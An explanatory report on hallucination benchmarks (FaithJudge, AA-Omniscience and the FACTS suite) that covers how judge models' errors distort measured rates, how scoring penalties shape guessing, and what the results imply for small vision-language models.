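FaithJudge uses the fact that different models often make similar mistakes on the same passage. It needs a passage for which people have already labelled several models' summaries. After a new model summarizes that passage, a judge (OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort) receives the passage, the older summaries with the annotators' marks and notes, and the new summary. The judge classifies the new summary as consistent or inconsistent, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries classified as inconsistent.

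Tamber and colleagues' conference poster includes an example in which Grok-3 summarized a news report about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The report calls the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic". Grok-3's summary left out "reportedly" and also said the plant had moved from the city of Xiamen, when it had only been due to go there. FaithJudge flagged both changes.

To test the method, the researchers hid the labels of one FaithBench summary at a time and gave the judge the other nine as labeled examples. They used only the summaries that most annotators had labeled unwanted or consistent. FaithJudge correctly identified 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81.3%) and 176 of 203 consistent ones (86.7%), for a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The same judge model, o3-mini, reached 68.8% without examples, using its better prompt. HHEM-2.1-Open reached 52.6%, or 66.7% when another model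 first split the summaries into separate claims.

Giving the judge more examples mainly raises its sensitivity and slightly lowers its specificity. The examples don't make a weak judge reliable, as Llama 3.1 8B reached only 60.8% with the same ones. Benign additions remain a problem even for o3-mini, which called 34 of the 84 summaries that contained them inconsistent.

FaithJudge also covers two tasks from RAGTruth, a dataset of labelled answers from six models. In one, a model answers a question from supplied passages. In the other, it writes an overview of a local business from structured data, such as its opening hours and customer reviews. The examples raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4% on the questions and from 75.1% to 85.1% on the business overviews.

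The method only works after people have labelled several responses to every source. Applying it to a private set of 7,731 articles like Vectara's would require tens of thousands of labelled summaries.

### Small models' rates under FaithJudge

The July 2025 leaderboard in Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) covers 46 models, with 511 responses from each. The table below lists the ten open-weight models with at most 12 billion parameters. The overall rate includes 72 FaithBench passages, which have no separate column. The last column gives HHEM's rate on the old leaderboard in August 2025.

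| Model | FaithJudge overall | RAGTruth summaries | Questions | Business overviews | HHEM, old board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 25.4% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 47.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% | 5.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 30.9% | 16.7% | 11.5% | 50.7% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 38.4% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 75.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 26.0% | 15.8% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
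| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 28.7% | 13.7% | 81.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.0% | 42.0% | 27.3% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.7% | 60.7% | 40.3% | 88.7% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67.7% | 64.7% | 44.6% | 88.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.3% | 74.0% | 58.3% | 89.3% | 25.2% |

All ten models are text-only, so the table gives no direct evidence about small VLMs, but it does show how much hallucination rates depend on the task. Phi-4-mini did as well as GPT-4o on the questions, with 7 hallucinated answers out of 139, but it hallucinated in three quarters of its business overviews, compared with a fifth for GPT-4o.

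The rates are higher than HHEM's partly because Tamber and colleagues dropped every RAGTruth source on which none of the six original models had hallucinated, which leaves harder material. They also count invalid responses, such as a failure to produce a meaningful summary, as hallucinated, whereas Vectara's main board leaves out refusals. Counting invalid responses may raise the smallest models' rates by several points.

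HHEM ranks Qwen2.5-7B ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, but FaithJudge ranks it well behind. Even on RAGTruth summaries alone, FaithJudge found hallucinations in 39 of Qwen's 150 summaries and 19 of Llama's. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. FaithBench's human annotators also found unwanted hallucinations in 73% of Qwen's summaries and 53% of Llama's. Harder material does not explain the change in order. Qwen could still be better on the easy documents that make up most of the old leaderboard, but it seems more likely that HHEM misses more of Qwen's mistakes than of Llama's.

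Tamber and colleagues compared automatic rankings of the ten models in FaithBench with the human ranking, counting all three kinds of hallucination. FaithJudge puts 6 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order from the human ranking, and HHEM's leaderboard reverses 16. Bao and colleagues had earlier found that the human ranking generally matched the leaderboard, and the leaderboard positions they list reverse only 5 pairs. The two papers probably used different editions of the leaderboard. Llama 3.1 8B was ahead of Qwen2.5-7B in the earlier edition.

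Changing the judge can also change the measured hallucination rates without changing the ranking much. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3-mini flagged 52 of them (10.2%), Gemini 2.0 Flash itself flagged 31 (6.1%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 (13.9%). All three judges still ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first or second among the three models compared.

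### How a judge's errors distort a rate

The effect of a judge's mistakes on a rate follows from its sensitivity and specificity. Let t be the true share of hallucinated summaries, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge flags a share s of the hallucinated summaries, which contributes t × s to the observed rate. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − c of the clean ones, which contributes (1 − t) × (1 − c). The observed rate r is therefore

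r = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − c)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%, and a model's true hallucination rate is 5%, the judge correctly flags 3.5% of all summaries and wrongly flags 2.85%, so the observed rate is about 6.4%. A second model with a true rate of 8% has an observed rate of about 8.4%. Both observed rates are too high, and the gap between the models shrinks from 3 points to 2.

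Collecting the terms in t shows why:

r = (1 − c) + t × (s + c − 1)

The first part, 1 − c, sets a minimum observed rate of 3% with this judge, even for a model that never hallucinates. The second part multiplies any difference between models' true rates by s + c − 1, here 0.67. Above a true rate of about 9%, missed hallucinations outnumber false alarms, so the observed rate is too low. A very small model with a true rate of 40% would have an observed rate of about 30%.

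These values for s and c are realistic. In Vectara's comparison, HHEM-2.3 has a sensitivity of 58.6% on summaries of shorter meetings and 73.2% on summaries of longer ones. The corresponding specificities are 97.2% and 98.8%, calculated as twice the reported balanced accuracy minus the sensitivity.

Solving for t gives the corrected rate:

t = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For an observed rate of 6.35%, this gives (0.0635 − 0.03) / 0.67, which is 5% again. Epidemiologists have used the same correction for imperfect medical tests since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. In practice s and c are unknown, so researchers estimate them by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of outputs,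 called a calibration set.

The correction is very sensitive to specificity when rates are low. Gemma 3 12B has an observed rate of 4.4% on Vectara's current board. With a sensitivity of 70%, the corrected rate is 0.6% if specificity is 96%, 2.1% if it is 97% and 3.5% if it is 98%. Gemma's true rate could therefore differ several-fold depending on the judge's specificity, which nobody has published for its summaries. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a weak judge makes the problem worse, because s + c − 1 is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates.

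### When the judge errs more often on one model

If the judge has the same s and c for every model, its errors shrink the measured differences between models but don't change their ranking, apart from chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this condition the judge-invariance assumption. It lets researchers calibrate a judge once and reuse the correction for other models.

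The assumption can easily fail. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 6%, but one copies phrases from the source and the other paraphrases freely. The judge's sensitivity is 70% for both, but its specificity is 97% for the first and 94% for the second, because it flags some faithful paraphrases as hallucinations. The observed rates are then 7.0% and 9.8%. Correcting both with the first model's specificity gives 6.0% and 10.2%, which widens the gap from 2.8 to 4.2 percentage points even though the true rates are equal.

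Real judges show signs of this. Tamber and colleagues found that FaithJudge flagged too few summaries, most evidently for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen. HHEM's rate for Qwen2.5-7B is low compared with the human labels, which suggests a similar problem. A correction calibrated on Llama's summaries would still understate Qwen's hallucination rate.

The remedy is to label some of each model's own outputs, which is slow. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled outputs to tune its judge's prompt and another 108 to check the result. Both samples were balanced using a first judge's faithfulness scores. Balancing helps because a random sample of 108 summaries from a model with a 5% hallucination rate would contain only five or six hallucinated ones, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

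### People miss hallucinations too

Calibration also assumes that the human labels are right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people who give a summary a single label often pass it if most of its sentences are correct. They had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then checked whether the human labels better matched the score of the worst sentence in each summary, as a strict rule requires, or the average score of all its sentences. The average was the better match for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two.

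The researchers also looked at summaries that people had judged faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. An annotator reread 78 of those sentences and found 61 unfaithful. FaithBench should miss fewer such errors, because its annotators marked individual passages and the worst mark decided a summary's label.

Small models were not reliable enough to replace the annotators. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the human reader on up to 28.6% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, compared with 10% to 14.3% for Qwen3-32B.

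Atasoy and colleagues found errors in human labels as well. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original label, two of the researchers reviewed the case and sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. They saw the models' written reasons but none from the original annotators, which may have swayed them.

When human annotators miss hallucinations in a calibration set, the model's corrected hallucination rate comes out lower than the true one. If the judge rightly flags a summary that the annotators passed, this counts as a false alarm and makes the judge's estimated specificity too low. The correction formula then subtracts too much.

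## AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions without documents

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows from memory, using short closed-book questions about law, medicine, programming and other fields. Its hallucination rate therefore measures factuality, whereas Vectara's measures faithfulness. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched the test in November 2025. Some of the rates look alarmingly high, such as 80% for Qwen3.5 4B, a small VLM, in March 2026. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. Of the remaining questions, it answered 80% wrongly and declined or half-answered the rest.

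### Writing and grading the questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a mostly automated process for writing questions. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 takes facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and turns them into questions with one short, exact answer, usually a name, date or number. The researchers want questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they try each one on models from many labs to make sure the final set is hard enough.

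The agent also rewrites or discards bad questions. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases do, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because a person can know Python very well without knowing that date. People then review the results. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The questions are all in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so knowledge of, say, Chinese tax law adds little to a Chinese model's score.

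The prompt includes the topic, an instruction to give only the answer, and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. The questions contain no images, so a VLM's image encoder is not used, as on Vectara's test. A VLM's AA-Omniscience rate therefore doesn't indicate whether it will invent a shopkeeper in a photograph of an empty stall. Artificial Analysis does use images in another test, HLE-Diamond, where 272 of the 1,000 questions include one, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

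A second model grades each answer against a reference answer. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

| Grade | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | not certain without checking a source |

Comparing two short answers is easier than HHEM's task, but it still takes some judgement. The grader's instructions in the paper require a number to be right to the last significant figure, but one of the examples accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. In another example, the question is who proposed a thought experiment, and the model's answer is "I don't know" followed by two candidates, one of them right. This counts as not attempted, so a guess carries no penalty if it follows an "I don't know". That seems fair, since the user gets a warning.

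### Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted answers. Artificial Analysis calculates

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The paper calls the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100 and is above zero only if the model gives more right answers than wrong ones. Abstentions and partial answers count as zero in the index, but they lower the hallucination rate because they are included in its denominator.

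Here are two invented models that each receive 100 questions and give no partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 30 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 40 |
| Declined | 70 | 30 |
| Net score | −10 | −10 |
| Hallucination rate | 20/90 = 22% | 40/70 = 57% |
| Right answers as a share of answers given | 10/30 = 33% | 30/70 = 43% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrong when it doesn't know the answer. Model B's rate is more than twice model A's. But when B does give an answer, it is more likely to be right than A, so a user has slightly more reason to believe an answer from B.

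A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining almost every question. If it declines all of them, its rate is 0% and its net score is 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Jackson and colleagues point this out and add that no model came close to doing it. The model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

The best current models also show why the rate needs another number beside it. On the October 2026 version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, with 68% and a net score of 46. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, 22%, and

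hallucination rate = (accuracy − net score) / (100 − accuracy)

which is 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and a net score of 54, and the same formula implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable knows more, but guesses on most of what it doesn't know.

Fable's hallucination rate is close to Qwen3.5 4B's 80%, but the two models differ greatly in reliability. Qwen answered about 70% of the questions incorrectly, on an earlier and easier version of the test.

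An 80% rate also doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong on everyday questions, which are much easier than the benchmark's. A model that knows the answers to 90% of everyday questions and guesses wrongly on 80% of the rest will be wrong 8% of the time. This assumes that it guesses as readily on easy questions as on hard ones, and Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their reliability groupings to questions of different difficulty.

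### The new grader and the new questions

Artificial Analysis has changed the grader twice. It first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than three other candidates did, including GPT-5. It switched to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026 because the old model was being retired, then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August.

Artificial Analysis (2026) calls the effect of the August change small, which may well be right, but its evidence comes from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests. Most models moved by less than a point on that index, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. AA-Omniscience's hallucination component made up only 4% of the index that summer, so a fall in a model's hallucination rate from 80% to 70% would raise its index score by 0.4 points. The August update also replaced the graders of two other tests and revised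 a fourth test, so the index scores can't isolate the change in hallucination rates. Some models' rates could have shifted by several points without contradicting the announcement.

Artificial Analysis applied the new grading to all the results on its site, so they remained comparable with one another. Rates quoted in articles from before August aren't strictly comparable with those on the site after the change.

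Version 1.1 followed in October 2026 and made a bigger difference. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, added new questions, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower as a result, and Artificial Analysis says the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. Small models may have lost much of their accuracy, since the easy questions are probably the ones they were getting right.

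Part of the new set is public as well. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Someone who has compressed or retrained a small VLM can therefore use the public questions to get a good estimate of its overall net score. This will stop working if developers train on those questions.

### What small VLMs scored

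In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis described its results for two families of small VLMs in *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) and *Gemma 4* (2026). The table adds their larger relatives, partly from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). All results are from version 1, before the August grader, with the models' reasoning mode on.

| Model | Total parameters | Net score |
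|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B | −24 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | −20 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 27B | −48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | −45 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4B | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9B | −56 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27B | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B A17B | 397B | −30 |

Qwen3.5 4B answered 12.8% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 80%. The 9B model answered 14.7% correctly and had a rate of 82%. Both gave wrong answers to about 70% of the questions. The 9B model's rate is higher because the denominator excludes correct answers, and it had more of them. The older, text-only Qwen3 4B had nearly the same accuracy as the newer 4B model, 12.7%, but a rate of 84%, so the newer model gave slightly fewer wrong answers.

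The small Gemma models score much better than Qwen's, and better than the large Gemma models. E4B scores −20, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 at −21. E4B is very unlikely to know more than Gemma 4 31B, so it must be giving fewer wrong answers. The formula above gives a rough estimate of its hallucination rate. If E4B got 13% of the questions right, like the small Qwens, its rate would be 38%. If it got 20% right, which is more than Claude 4.5 Haiku did, its rate would be 50%. The 31B model's net score of −45 means that it got at least 45% of the questions wrong and that its hallucination rate was also at least 45%. If it got 20% right, its rate was 81%.

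A model can handle images well and still often make up facts. On MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, Qwen3.5 9B scored 69.2% and the 4B model 65.4%, well ahead of Ministral 3 8B from the French company Mistral, at 46.0%. The Qwen models would be the obvious choice of the three for questions about a chart, but they usually make up an answer when asked for a figure they don't know without a chart or document to consult.

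Newer small VLMs have come out since those articles. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 12B* dates that model to June 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* includes Liquid AI's LFM3-VL-2B. The site's model pages chart "1 − hallucination rate", so a higher figure is better there. The site's "small" class is so wide that Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks 7B models alongside a 33B one that few laptops could run at full precision.

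### Bigger models know more but don't always guess less

Among the open-weight models in the paper, accuracy clearly rises with parameter count, as one would expect if a model has to store facts in its parameters. The small Qwen results fit this pattern. Hallucination rates don't fall steadily as models get larger. Jackson and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone can't predict the net score either. They cite NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a text-only model that beat others of its size or larger.

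There are examples among the largest models too. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models. It answered fewer questions correctly, but its hallucination rate of 51% was one of the lowest at the time.

By April 2026 Artificial Analysis was saying that poor AA-Omniscience scores were known to correlate with small model size. The Qwen3.5 family fits this pattern, with net scores improving from −57 at 4 billion parameters to −30 at 397 billion. The Gemma 4 family doesn't, because its two smallest models have its two best scores, as Artificial Analysis had reported only a week earlier. The most likely explanation is that size largely determines how many questions a model can answer correctly, while training determines how it responds to the rest. The net score combines both effects, so it can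 rise or fall with size depending on the family. The v1.1 page shows the effect of size better because it charts accuracy, net score and hallucination rate separately against total parameters.

### Whether grading teaches models to guess

Jackson and colleagues took the idea of penalizing wrong answers partly from a 2025 OpenAI paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. Most benchmarks report only the share of correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Because developers want high scores, their training favours models that guess, and those models also guess in real use.

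The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a model thinks its best answer has a probability q of being right, and a wrong answer costs k points. Answering has an expected value of

q − k(1 − q)

and declining is worth 0, so answering pays when q is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any chance at all makes a guess worthwhile. With AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 0.5, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a possible revision, the threshold is 33%.

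This makes a big difference for a small model. Of Qwen3.5 4B's answers that were either right or wrong, only about 15% were right. On a test that reports only accuracy, it would still do best to answer every question, but on AA-Omniscience it could raise its net score from −57 to 0 by never answering.

The argument is convincing, but it can't be the whole explanation, because developers all faced much the same benchmarks and their models behave very differently. In the paper, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of 81%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%. The two ends of the Gemma 4 family also differ a lot, even though they come from a single developer. Kalai and colleagues could reply that some teams care less about leaderboards than others. Even so, a developer can train a model to guess less without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

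A penalty also rewards a model for declining, whether or not it declines the right questions. Replacing a random 65% of Qwen3.5 4B's answers with "I don't know" would raise its net score to −20, the same as Gemma 4 E4B's, and cut its hallucination rate from 80% to about 26%, the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku's. The remaining answers would be no more accurate. So neither a low hallucination rate nor an improved net score proves that a model can tell which questions it would get wrong.

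The share of given answers that are right is a better check on whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong, because random declining leaves that share unchanged. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of all questions right, but its hallucination rate implies that it got about 22% wrong, so roughly 42% of its right-or-wrong answers were right. GPT-5 at high effort answered more than twice as many questions correctly, but its share was only slightly higher, at 44%. Haiku must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Whether Gemma 4 E4B does the same depends on its accuracy. At 13% accuracy, about 28% of its right-or-wrong answers would be right, nearly twice Qwen3.5 4B's share, but at 4% its declining would be no more selective than random.

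The size of the penalty is also a choice, and it can determine which model scores higher. Models A and B in the earlier example tie at −10 when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point. If a wrong answer deducts half a point, A scores 0 and B scores 10. If it deducts two points, A scores −30 and B scores −50. Artificial Analysis accepts that attempts which may fail are useful in some kinds of work, such as writing code, where the programmer can run the result to check it. Guessing is more dangerous when the answer is a dose of medicine.

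Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that have little knowledge but rarely guess may suit software that can search, because the software can look up the answers they don't give. This should matter especially for small VLMs, which will never hold as many facts as a model a hundred times their size. On a phone with no connection, such a model would leave most hard questions unanswered, though the user would probably still be better off than with Qwen's guesses.

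## The FACTS suite, which sets summaries, questions and images side by side

Vectara and Artificial Analysis test overlapping but different sets of models, so their leaderboards make it hard to tell how much a model's standing depends on the task. The FACTS suite gives the same models four different tests. Google DeepMind runs it with Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, and launched it with results for 15 models, according to its *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). All four scores are percentages of acceptable answers, so higher is better. Subtracting a score from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate, because an answer can also fail by leaving something out.

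### The four tests

| Test | What the model receives | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | a document and a request about it | 1,719 | summarize a study of pregnancy after 40 |
| Parametric | a closed-book question | 2,104 | who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*? |
| Search | a harder question and a web search tool | 1,884 | what do three boxers' birth years add up to? |
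| Multimodal | an image and a question | 1,522 | what genus is this butterfly? |

The overall FACTS score is the unweighted average of the suite's four benchmark scores. Google DeepMind has published 3,513 of the test items, and Kaggle keeps the rest private and runs the models itself.

The grounding requests come from an earlier test that Google DeepMind (2024) built from documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Each request asks for a summary, answer or rewrite based only on the document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each response, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared the judges with human raters on 320 responses. GPT-5 rejected 27% of the responses that people had accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17%. A grounding score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the responses contained a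 hallucination.

For the closed-book test, the researchers started with questions that interest many users and chose those on the least common topics. They then kept only the questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. Three people checked each remaining question and its answer, and the answer had to appear in Wikipedia. In the search test, every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so differences in score don't come from one company having a better index.

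### How the image test grades an answer

For each image question, human annotators write a rubric listing the relevant facts and mark as essential those that a satisfactory answer needs. A judge model then gives two verdicts on each answer. The coverage verdict is whether the answer includes the essential facts, and the no-contradiction verdict is whether it avoids contradicting the rubric, common knowledge or the image. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both.

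One question asks for a detailed description of a mural that shows the letters A to I, with the last two in yellow to spell "hi". A model's answer covered all four essential facts but also said that the artist's signature was in white at the bottom right of the mural. The signature is in black below the mural. Although this detail was non-essential, the whole answer failed because it contradicted the image.

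Another question shows a locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The model identified the locomotive but wrote that the type dated from 1939 and that this engine was built in 1945. The rubric gives 1949, so the model failed on the date. The question is ambiguous because "introduced" could refer to the design, the engine or its service on that railway, and a human grader might well have been more lenient.

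The no-contradiction verdict is narrower than the definition of hallucination used so far, because an unsupported statement can pass. If a VLM describes the photo of the orange stall and adds that the stall has traded since 1950, nothing in the picture or in common knowledge contradicts it.

The judge's scores agree only moderately with human ones. For the share of essential facts that an answer covers, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.64, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. When Cheng and colleagues converted coverage into pass or fail, the judge's macro F1 was 72.3 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a given kind of case that a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and macro F1 averages this over passes and failures. For contradictions, the macro F1 was 78.2. The judge flagged 78% of the contradictions but also 18% of the cases without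 one. If it did the same on the leaderboard, a model that never contradicted anything would still lose about 18 points.

On coverage, the judge failed 36% of the answers that people had passed. Three Gemini models scored above about 64% on coverage at launch, which would be impossible if the judge had failed good answers at the same rate on the leaderboard, so it was probably more lenient there than on the sample. Some of the failures in this test are still the judge's mistakes.

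### Failing by omission

The highest score on the image test at launch was 46.9%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheng and colleagues publish each model's accuracy, coverage and no-contradiction scores. Subtracting accuracy from the no-contradiction score gives the share of answers that failed only because they left out essential facts. GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions in 65.1% of its answers but was accurate in only 41.5%, so this share was 23.6%.

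| Model | Accurate | Omission only | Contradiction only | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 11.9% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5% | 23.6% | 17.3% | 17.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 6.3% | 32.1% | 35.9% |

GPT-5 mini had contradictions in 35% of its answers, the lowest share of the 15 models, but ranked fifth on accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above it on accuracy despite having contradictions in 41% of its answers, so ranking the two models only by false statements would reverse their order.

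The same thing could easily happen with small VLMs. A model asked to describe the stall might write "a stall selling oranges and lemons". If the annotators had marked the green awning and the empty counter as essential, this answer would fail even though it contains no hallucinations. It would get full marks on a test that counts only false statements.

The grounding test has a similar safeguard. The judges fail any response that doesn't properly address the request, even if the document supports every word. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This is faithful to the report but doesn't help the user, because it names none of the reasons. Vectara's rate has no such check, so the same sentence would probably count as a summary without hallucinations.

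### Where the order changes

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% | 25.7% | 53.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
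| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |

OpenAI's o3 came fourth of the 15 models on closed-book questions and second to last on grounding. Grok 4 came third on closed-book questions and second to last on images. Across all 15, the Spearman correlation between the grounding and closed-book scores is about 0.28. This estimate is imprecise with so few models, but a strong correlation would very likely have shown up.

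Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book test of knowledge but 5 points lower on the grounding test, which measures how well a model sticks to a document. Both changes exceed the margin of error of about 2 points on each score. The lower grounding score is consistent with Vectara's finding that Gemini-3-pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on summaries.

Some of the differences come from how Google built the tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding and last on search, but the researchers had removed every search question it could answer without searching, which must have lowered its search score. The two models that judged the grounding test were also ranked on it, and came second and third. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to favour their own outputs, and say they used two judges to reduce the effect. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New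 Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* cautions more generally that Google is both referee and competitor. The concern is reasonable, but being from the same family as a judge clearly isn't enough to do well, since OpenAI's o4 mini and o3 had the two lowest grounding scores.

### No small open-weight model at launch

All 15 models in the launch results are proprietary, so the suite has no launch score for Gemma, Qwen or any other small open-weight VLM. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are poor substitutes because their developers publish neither their sizes nor their weights. Gemini's results don't apply to Gemma either, even though Google DeepMind makes both.

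A missing score is not evidence for or against a small model. A researcher could estimate the score by running the model on the public items, which include 711 of the image questions, and grading the answers with the same judges. Any comparison with the published scores would be approximate, because those average the public and private halves.

The closed-book test, however, would be unfair to open-weight models. The researchers chose questions that five strong open-weight models had all failed, so any of those five would score close to zero. Small open-weight models, which store fewer facts and often learn from similar data, would probably do nearly as badly. The filter was a sensible way to keep the comparison among proprietary models unbiased, but it would exaggerate the gap between those models and a small one like Gemma 4 E4B. The researchers describe no such filter for the grounding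 and image tests, so a buyer of a small VLM would learn more from those two.

### How summarizing differs from answering questions

A summary can be checked using only the text it summarizes. The correct answer to a closed-book question isn't in the prompt, so the test's makers have to establish it beforehand, which makes grading easier. A judge of summaries has to compare every statement with a document that may run to thousands of words, and HHEM and the FACTS grounding judges make many errors in that comparison.

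Stored facts also help a model answer closed-book questions but can make its summaries less faithful. Without the relevant fact, a model can answer a closed-book question only by a lucky guess. To summarize a text, it needs general knowledge of language and enough of the subject to follow the text, but it may also add remembered facts that aren't in the source, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it overhelped. A small model that knows nothing about Mexican locomotives, for example, will struggle with closed-book questions about them but can summarize an article about them with hardly any disadvantage.

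Declining is often the right response to a closed-book question, and how a test scores it can greatly affect the results. The FACTS paper reports how often each model declined, which allows a rough estimate of the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Omniscience (wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct). The last column of the table gives this estimate, counting every response that was neither correct nor declined as wrong.

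| Model, FACTS closed-book test | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Rate by the AA-Omniscience formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 5.1% | 32.3% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in the suite but would have a very high hallucination rate. GPT-5 mini had nearly the lowest accuracy but would have a low hallucination rate, because it declined to answer two thirds of the questions. GPT-5 mini did much better on the search test, scoring 67.9%. This fits the suggestion by Jackson and colleagues that a model that knows little but rarely guesses can work well with a search tool.

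A model has much less reason to decline a summary than a closed-book question, because it is given the document. Vectara excludes refusals from its hallucination rate, and the FACTS grounding test counts an unhelpful response as a failure. Training a model to say "I don't know" more often may therefore greatly change its closed-book hallucination rate without changing its summaries.

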